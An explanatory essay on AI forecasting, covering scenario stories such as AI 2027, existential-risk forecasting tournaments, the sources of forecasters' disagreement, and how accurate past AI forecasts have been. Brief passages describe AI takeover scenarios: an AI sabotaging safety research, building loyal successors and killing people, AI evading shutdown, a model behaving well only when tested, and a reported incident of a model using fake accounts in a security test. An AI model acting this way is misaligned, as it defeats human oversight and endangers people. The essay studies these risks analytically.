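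### A forecast told as a story

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, is a detailed year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo worked forwards, whereas most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. The original title included the phrase "Daniel's median future", which is slightly misleading because a whole story can't have a median. He meant that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible.

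Some of Kokotajlo's predictions came true early. He expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog of his later co-author Scott Alexander. A predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027* (2025). They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. More than a hundred people gave feedback. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. AI then speeds up AI research until AI systems far surpass people. OpenBrain staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives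 votes on whether to slow down.

The story has two endings, which diverge at that vote. In the first, the company keeps racing, its AI builds successors loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. The team then wrote a more hopeful ending, in which the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said the team had wanted a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe. They could not write one that seemed realistic, because the political assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. This suggests the team thought the safe path was narrow, though a few writers' failure to imagine a way out is not strong evidence that none exists. In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which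 the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is a proposal and not a prediction, so it doesn't show that the team had come to think such a deal likely.

Lifland also explained why a realistic story can't just include the most likely event at every step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, nothing extraordinary will probably happen, so an author who always chose the most likely event would write five years without a surprise. The chance of that is only $0.97^{60}$, or 16%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises.

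### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of AGI (the mode). Many readers took the title to mean that they were confident about 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The median is later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, even though this person sees an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

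When the team began writing, 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A long story is much harder to update than a number, and Lifland told AXRP that changing the dates would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team mostly left them alone.

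In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030. Several newspapers compared the new figures with the year previously given as most likely, which exaggerated the change. Sarma and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake in describing Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, although they cite the post that corrects it. Language models drafted most of their report, so its factual claims are worth checking even though the researchers checked every reference.

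### War games

A war game starts from a scenario and lets people decide what happens next. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project has run one more than thirty times. The game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after China has stolen the American model, because the group thinks later events are much harder to predict.

Most games end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes does not. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The games can reveal moves that a single author would have missed. But the share of games that end in war is not an estimate of the chance of war, because every game has the same starting point and rules, and players who risk nothing may gamble more readily than real leaders.

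### Why detail misleads

The main objection to detailed stories comes from the rules of probability. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

A story with twenty details, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 12% chance of being entirely right. Yet detail often makes a story more convincing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In its best-known example, people read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of a hundred such women would fit each description, so the wording of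 the question explains part of the effect.

Professional analysts also commit the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion was only one way the suspension could come about.

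The two sets of answers were inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Mentioning an invasion may have made a break in relations seem too likely, or the first group's estimate may have been too low because it hadn't thought of an invasion. Readers of *AI 2027* face the same problem. They have a reason to raise their estimate of the risk if the story shows them a route to disaster they had overlooked, but not if it only makes a familiar route more vivid. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a story partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which is the effect critics worry about.

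Lifland and his coauthors never claimed that the whole story was likely. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals of the story's AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. They defend the detail because it forces a writer to notice gaps. Someone who writes "governments will respond" can leave the response vague, but someone writing a story has to say which government does what, and when, and may then find that an earlier chapter made this impossible.

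Detail also lets other people check the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted readers to publish their disagreements so that years later it would be clear who had been right. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the story's pace. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo had already challenged future critics to show something they wrote in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare two forecasters, but few people write such stories, so a forecaster could win for lack of competition. A story could also be more accurate than its rivals and still not be reliable enough to plan around.

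These replies justify writing detailed stories, but they don't remove the bias in reading them. Readers can reduce that bias by asking which parts of the conclusion would still hold if the details changed. The conclusion of *AI 2027* depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, but not on China stealing a model in any particular month.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

When a policy works in some scenarios and fails in others, planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely, and a set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't help them do so. In 2020 Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments had identified the first superforecasters, proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners write scenarios and look for early events that would be more likely in one than in another. Forecasters then estimate the chances of those events, and planners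 use the estimates to judge which scenario seems to be unfolding.

Suppose planners using the grid above ask whether an AI system will complete a month-long software project without help by the end of 2027. They think this has a probability $a$ of 70% if progress is fast and $b$ of 20% if it is slow. If forecasters give it a probability $f$ of 55%, the implied probability $w$ of fast progress is

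$$w = \frac{f-b}{a-b} = \frac{0.55-0.20}{0.70-0.20} = 70\%$$

The question's probability has to differ widely between the two scenarios. If the two probabilities were 70% and 60%, a one-point change in the forecast would move the scenario's estimated probability by ten points. With the original probabilities, a forecast of 80% would give an impossible 120%, which would mean that the planners misjudged the conditional probabilities or left out a faster future. Questions about control are harder to write, because a system that recognises tests may behave well whether or not control is easy.

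Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AI forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially those that nobody has prepared for. They also want forecasters to estimate how a policy would change the outcome, because officials can't decide what to do about an event just from knowing that it has a 20% chance of happening.

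They suggest signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research. But they warn against committing to a fixed response to each sign, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. They note that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that none led to a dramatic change in policy. That history could equally support firmer commitments, because a government that has promised only to reconsider can easily do nothing.

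## Why forecasters still disagree about existential risk

Published estimates of existential risk from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they are answers to different questions. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed the same questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament with superforecasters and specialists. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller study that followed in 2023, with "sceptics" and "concerned" participants.

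The table compares their results with other estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading AI models, and Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

| Who, and by what method | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, multiplying six steps | 2021 | Power-seeking AI drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
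| Bates, simulation from 42 people's answers | 2022 | Out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming AGI is invented | None | 1.6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
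| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, survey | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Sceptics, after eight weeks of debate | 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, after the same debate | 2023 | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| Summit attendees, survey | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
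| LEAP experts, panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
| Hubinger, personal view | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |

The group figures are medians, except for Bates's, which is a geometric mean of odds. The safest comparisons are between two groups in the same study. The questions about 10% of people dying are similar enough to compare across studies, but the drop from 12% to 5% does not show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the 12% came from AI specialists, while the LEAP panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

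The other rows are too different to compare directly. Summit attendees could include nuclear war in their estimates, and the surveyed researchers could include disempowerment that left everyone alive. Hubinger's figure covers only a decade. Harford also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

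### Four months of argument

Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy once outcomes are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that reveal much about the long run. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, therefore also paid participants for persuading others. On long-range questions, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's median forecast.

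The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They went through four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the two kinds of team, so that people had to answer arguments from the other side.
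4. Each team read another team's written explanations, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was much wider for AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

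Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of this gap. Superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk if AGI arrived by 2070. But quadrupling it gives only about 1.5%, half the experts' figure, even though the experts had not assumed that AGI would arrive by then.

### Why ideal reasoners would have agreed

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule on different private evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's current credences, then those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

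For example, suppose two forecasters both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. One finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of catastrophe and moves to 50%. The other finds independent evidence that is equally strong in the opposite direction and moves to 1.2%. If they exchange these numbers, without sharing the evidence itself, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both return to 10%. In harder cases, agreement may take several rounds of exchange, as the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982.

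Participants in the tournament had four months to exchange forecasts and explain their evidence. Ideal Bayesians with a common prior should have moved much closer together in that time. But real forecasters have no particular reason to share a prior, and they may doubt that the other side is updating properly. A forecaster who thinks an opponent is biased can hear a high estimate without taking it as evidence that the risk is high.

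Forecasters with different priors can continue to disagree even if they interpret all new evidence in the same way. Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds never changes. For example, suppose two forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.38% and 3%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of extinction. Their estimates rise to 3.7% and 23.6%, and the gap between them grows from less than 3 percentage points to about 20.

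Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in participants' forecasts makes sense if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

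This evidence fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Near-term questions leave less room for disagreement because everyone can extend the same trends, whereas long-range forecasts depend more on priors and theory. People who reasoned honestly from different priors could therefore also agree about 2025 and disagree about 2100. People often overestimate how many others share their view, and they can do so whether or not the view is correct.

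The tournament also found that people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, but the pattern could also arise if people assume that others agree with them. When most estimates are low, someone who assumes this will predict the group well if their own estimate is low and badly if it is high.

### A second attempt with fewer people

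Some readers suspected that the participants had not engaged properly. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussions.

The follow-up study in April and May 2023 was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

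The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept either annual world economic output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On each call they had to summarise the other person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics also read background material on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

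The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the change came from outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

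The final medians differ by a factor of nearly 170, compared with a factor of eight in the tournament. The study's organisers chose people from opposite ends of the range, so the larger factor doesn't measure how far apart superforecasters and experts usually are. The study is more useful for testing explanations of the disagreement.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used. A reader commenting on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* did spot one notable omission. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith also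 differ over whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires many steps.

### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of a larger disputed claim. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes that would be resolved by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. A good crux must concern an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would greatly change people's estimates of the risk.

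One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

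An individual participant could learn somewhat more from the question best suited to them. For at least half the participants in each group, that question was at least 5% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. For a concerned participant who put the risk at 25%, an event 5% as informative would have a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to about 6% if it happened and raise it to about 30% if it did not.

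The effects are small partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and follows Bayes' rule can expect at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%, so no question could give them a high chance of moving close to the concerned group. The researchers may also have missed better questions, and they did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together.

Even dramatic events would leave the sceptics' estimates far below 20%. If AI killed large numbers of people in two events by 2030, with more deaths in the second, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe only to 1.3%. If most people who had thought carefully about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) agreed that a theoretical solution should work, the concerned group's median would drop to 2% and the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Neither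 group's median moved for some popular topics, such as whether AI would help raise American economic growth to 4% a year.

People may also interpret the same event differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when a question describes an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person pictures a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that technically qualifies. Real incidents can also be ambiguous. When Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer during a British security test, worried people could see a model ignoring limits on its behaviour, and sceptics could see a badly isolated test.

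### Disagreement about speed and outcomes

Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes in the dispute about AGI: whether developers can reach it by scaling up present methods (the capability crux), how quickly AI transforms society (the diffusion crux), and how quickly AI's capabilities grow (the takeoff crux).

The participants in the 2023 study hardly disagreed about whether AI would become highly capable this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The sceptics' median estimate was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. This gap fits the diffusion and takeoff cruxes much better than the capability crux. Some sceptics expected AI to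 need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and thought many tasks would still require people.

The groups' forecasts are much closer when the question covers a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or lead people to rate their own lives as very poor. The medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Both the period and the set of outcomes changed, so the result can't show how much each change narrowed the gap.

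Changing only the severity has a smaller effect. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the groups is far lower than for existential catastrophe, but the difference in percentage points is larger. One critic of the study thought only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected would meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe, since AI could take control without destroying the economy or killing nearly everyone.

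Differences over speed and definitions explain only part of the dispute about danger. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Two people could agree on all three of Sarma and colleagues' cruxes and still disagree about each of these questions.

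### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out when more intelligent ones arrived. Both groups began with a reference class but chose different ones, so this is not a dispute between the outside view and the inside view.

The choice affects who has to supply an argument. One commenter on the study suggested that sceptics can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while people who expect a break with the past must explain why it will happen, so they end up making long arguments whether or not they generally like them. Another commenter agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough.

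Disagreement from sceptics with good short-range forecasting records is a fair reason to lower a high estimate of existential risk somewhat, although those records may not carry over to questions about 2100. By the same reasoning, the sceptics have grounds to raise their estimates, because their arguments failed to persuade people who had studied AI for years.

A related difference is how far people trust theory when they have little direct evidence. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks this may be the main source of disagreement among machine learning researchers. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. This is a general difference in outlook only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, and the study covered only AI. If the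 group trusts them only about AI, its members may be making an exception for a conclusion they already accept.

The tournament offers some indirect evidence about why forecasters disagree, because people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A specific argument about AI can't easily explain that pattern, but a general view of how fragile civilisation is could, and so could a habit of writing down larger numbers. Someone who expects powerful AI may also expect it to help people make biological weapons, which would connect the AI and pandemic estimates more directly.

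### Selection and social pressure

People who worry about AI risk are more likely to study it, which probably raises specialists' estimates. The same selection effect should apply to people who study nuclear war or pandemics, and experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for those risks. Selection could therefore explain why experts give higher estimates in general. The gap is much wider for AI, however, so selection would have to be stronger there to explain it. This is plausible in a young field that many people joined because they were worried.

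Social influence may keep the groups apart once they have formed. For each group, the most informative question was whether other people would change their estimates of extinction risk from AI. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median estimate to at least 5% by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. The median sceptic's forecasts gave this second question no informational value.

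Following trusted colleagues can be sensible, because if they change their minds they have probably learned something. Rosenberg et al. think the participants were more likely doing this than simply conforming, although their study could not separate the two. Either way, the participants' views are less independent than they look, and eleven people who defer to the same few researchers provide much less evidence than eleven who worked out their answers alone.

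People also make forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Harford mentions making conversation, attracting attention and building a reputation. A safety researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible might have to give up a career that feels extremely important. Superforecasters have less at stake, though they may not want to be known for predicting a disaster that never came. Knowing about these pressures doesn't tell us which estimate is closer to the truth.

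### What changed in 2026

Superforecasters and experts now largely agree about when AGI will arrive. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. In spring 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if it came, it would arrive by 2047, which together imply a 40% chance by 2047. Some of the increase comes from the newer definition, which leaves out physical work, but the superforecasters' median date was also three years earlier than the experts'.

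The superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

The evidence about risk is less complete. In May and June, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups therefore consider serious accidents or attacks likely. But this is weak evidence that they agree about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

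Experts' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If forecasters agreed that progress will be rapid, many low estimates could therefore rise about fivefold. That would raise the sceptics' 2023 estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below 20%.

AI forecasters have not resolved the disagreement either. The four models' median of 12.3% for 2100 is close to the tournament experts' 12%, but their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were also trained on human writing, which includes many of the arguments and forecasts in dispute, so their estimates are not independent of the human debate.

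Some people who were already worried became more worried. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers named in the concerned group's best crux, warned in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself thinks humanity could lose control in 2027 but probably won't. If sceptics don't raise their own risk estimates as much, the two groups may be disagreeing more about risk even as their dates converge.

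Asking the tournament's participants about extinction again would be the clearest test. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 5% chance that the superforecasters' median forecast would reach 5% by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave a 30% chance.

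## How accurate the methods have been on AI so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but many shorter forecasts about AI have come due since 2022. Most forecasts of what AI systems could do were too cautious, and forecasters with excellent records of predicting political events missed by more than AI specialists did. Older studies found that expertise helps with some long-range questions but not others, and that simple trend lines are hard to beat.

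### Long-range forecasts before the AI boom

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from the 1950s. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but far enough away that they would not be proved wrong in mid-career. Non-experts favoured the same range, as did the people who made 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

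That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016, and both authors accepted the correction. They had read one column as separating experts from non-experts, when it recorded how each person had arrived at a date. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups' predictions therefore differ, but the data are sparse, and a difference in dates doesn't show who is more accurate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding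 as a reason for caution.

Politics offers a cleaner test, because researchers can write precise questions in advance and wait for the outcomes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

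| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Experts on the topic | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear experts easily beat a rule that always predicts no change. They also beat a rule that gives every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, expertise made no real difference, and as the time horizon lengthened, errors grew two and a half times as fast. Tetlock, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, called the nuclear experts' success the surprise finding, because earlier work had suggested that specialists in world politics struggle to beat well-informed generalists.

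The samples were very small, with four of 13 forecasters counted as nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of a technology that changes every few months.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a common mistake about risks that build up over time. If an event has a chance $f$ of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within $T$ years is

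$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A 1% annual chance becomes 63% over a century. Some people add up the yearly chances and answer 100%, while others in effect average them and answer 1%.

The costs of energy technologies are a closer comparison to AI, since they often follow measurable trends. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked past forecasts for six technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Compared with the experts, the simple statistical models gave ranges that contained the true cost much more often and central estimates that were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

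One of the models was Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If $x$ is the number of units made so far and $C_1$ is the cost of the first, the cost of the next is

$$C(x) = C_1 x^{-b}$$

With $b = 0.32$, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by making forecasts from various past dates as if later data were unknown. Wright's law did best. But models like this need past data to extrapolate from. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that experts are often the only source for a new technology because nobody has collected the data yet. AI forecasters have years of data on benchmark scores and computing power, but almost none on catastrophes.

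### The 2022 tournament's first results

Forecasters were already underestimating AI progress before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores. The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by mid-2022, but it scored 50.3%. Sarma and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred in this series of forecasts, which continued to 2023.

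The same thing happened in the tournament, which involved more people. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to the results AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
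|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but it surprised the superforecasters much more. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in clean energy, where progress was slow, so their advantage on AI may have come partly from a general tendency to expect technical change.

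Members of the public did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of tournament participants. But individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Anyone who prefers a considered judgement about AI to extending the trend therefore needs a reason to think the trend is about to change.

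The Olympiad result had also been the subject of a well-known disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden leaps. Christiano expected smoother progress and put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms in February 2022. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, which is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

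$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1$$

Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits, because both men thought that outcome likely. Yudkowsky earned one bit by winning, which would move someone evenly divided between the two views only to 67% for Yudkowsky's. Christiano's forecast was still more than three times as high as the superforecasters'.

Luck also affected the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, the same systems would have missed gold and the superforecasters' 2.3% would have looked better. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence because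 they don't depend on the questions in a single exam.

### What 2026 overtook

Many forecasts by the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel were too low, even though they started forecasting in 2025, when they knew about ChatGPT and reasoning models. Todd, who joined the panel that August, compared some of the forecasts with events in October 2026. The first two rows of the table give Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most other people's.

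| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
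| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

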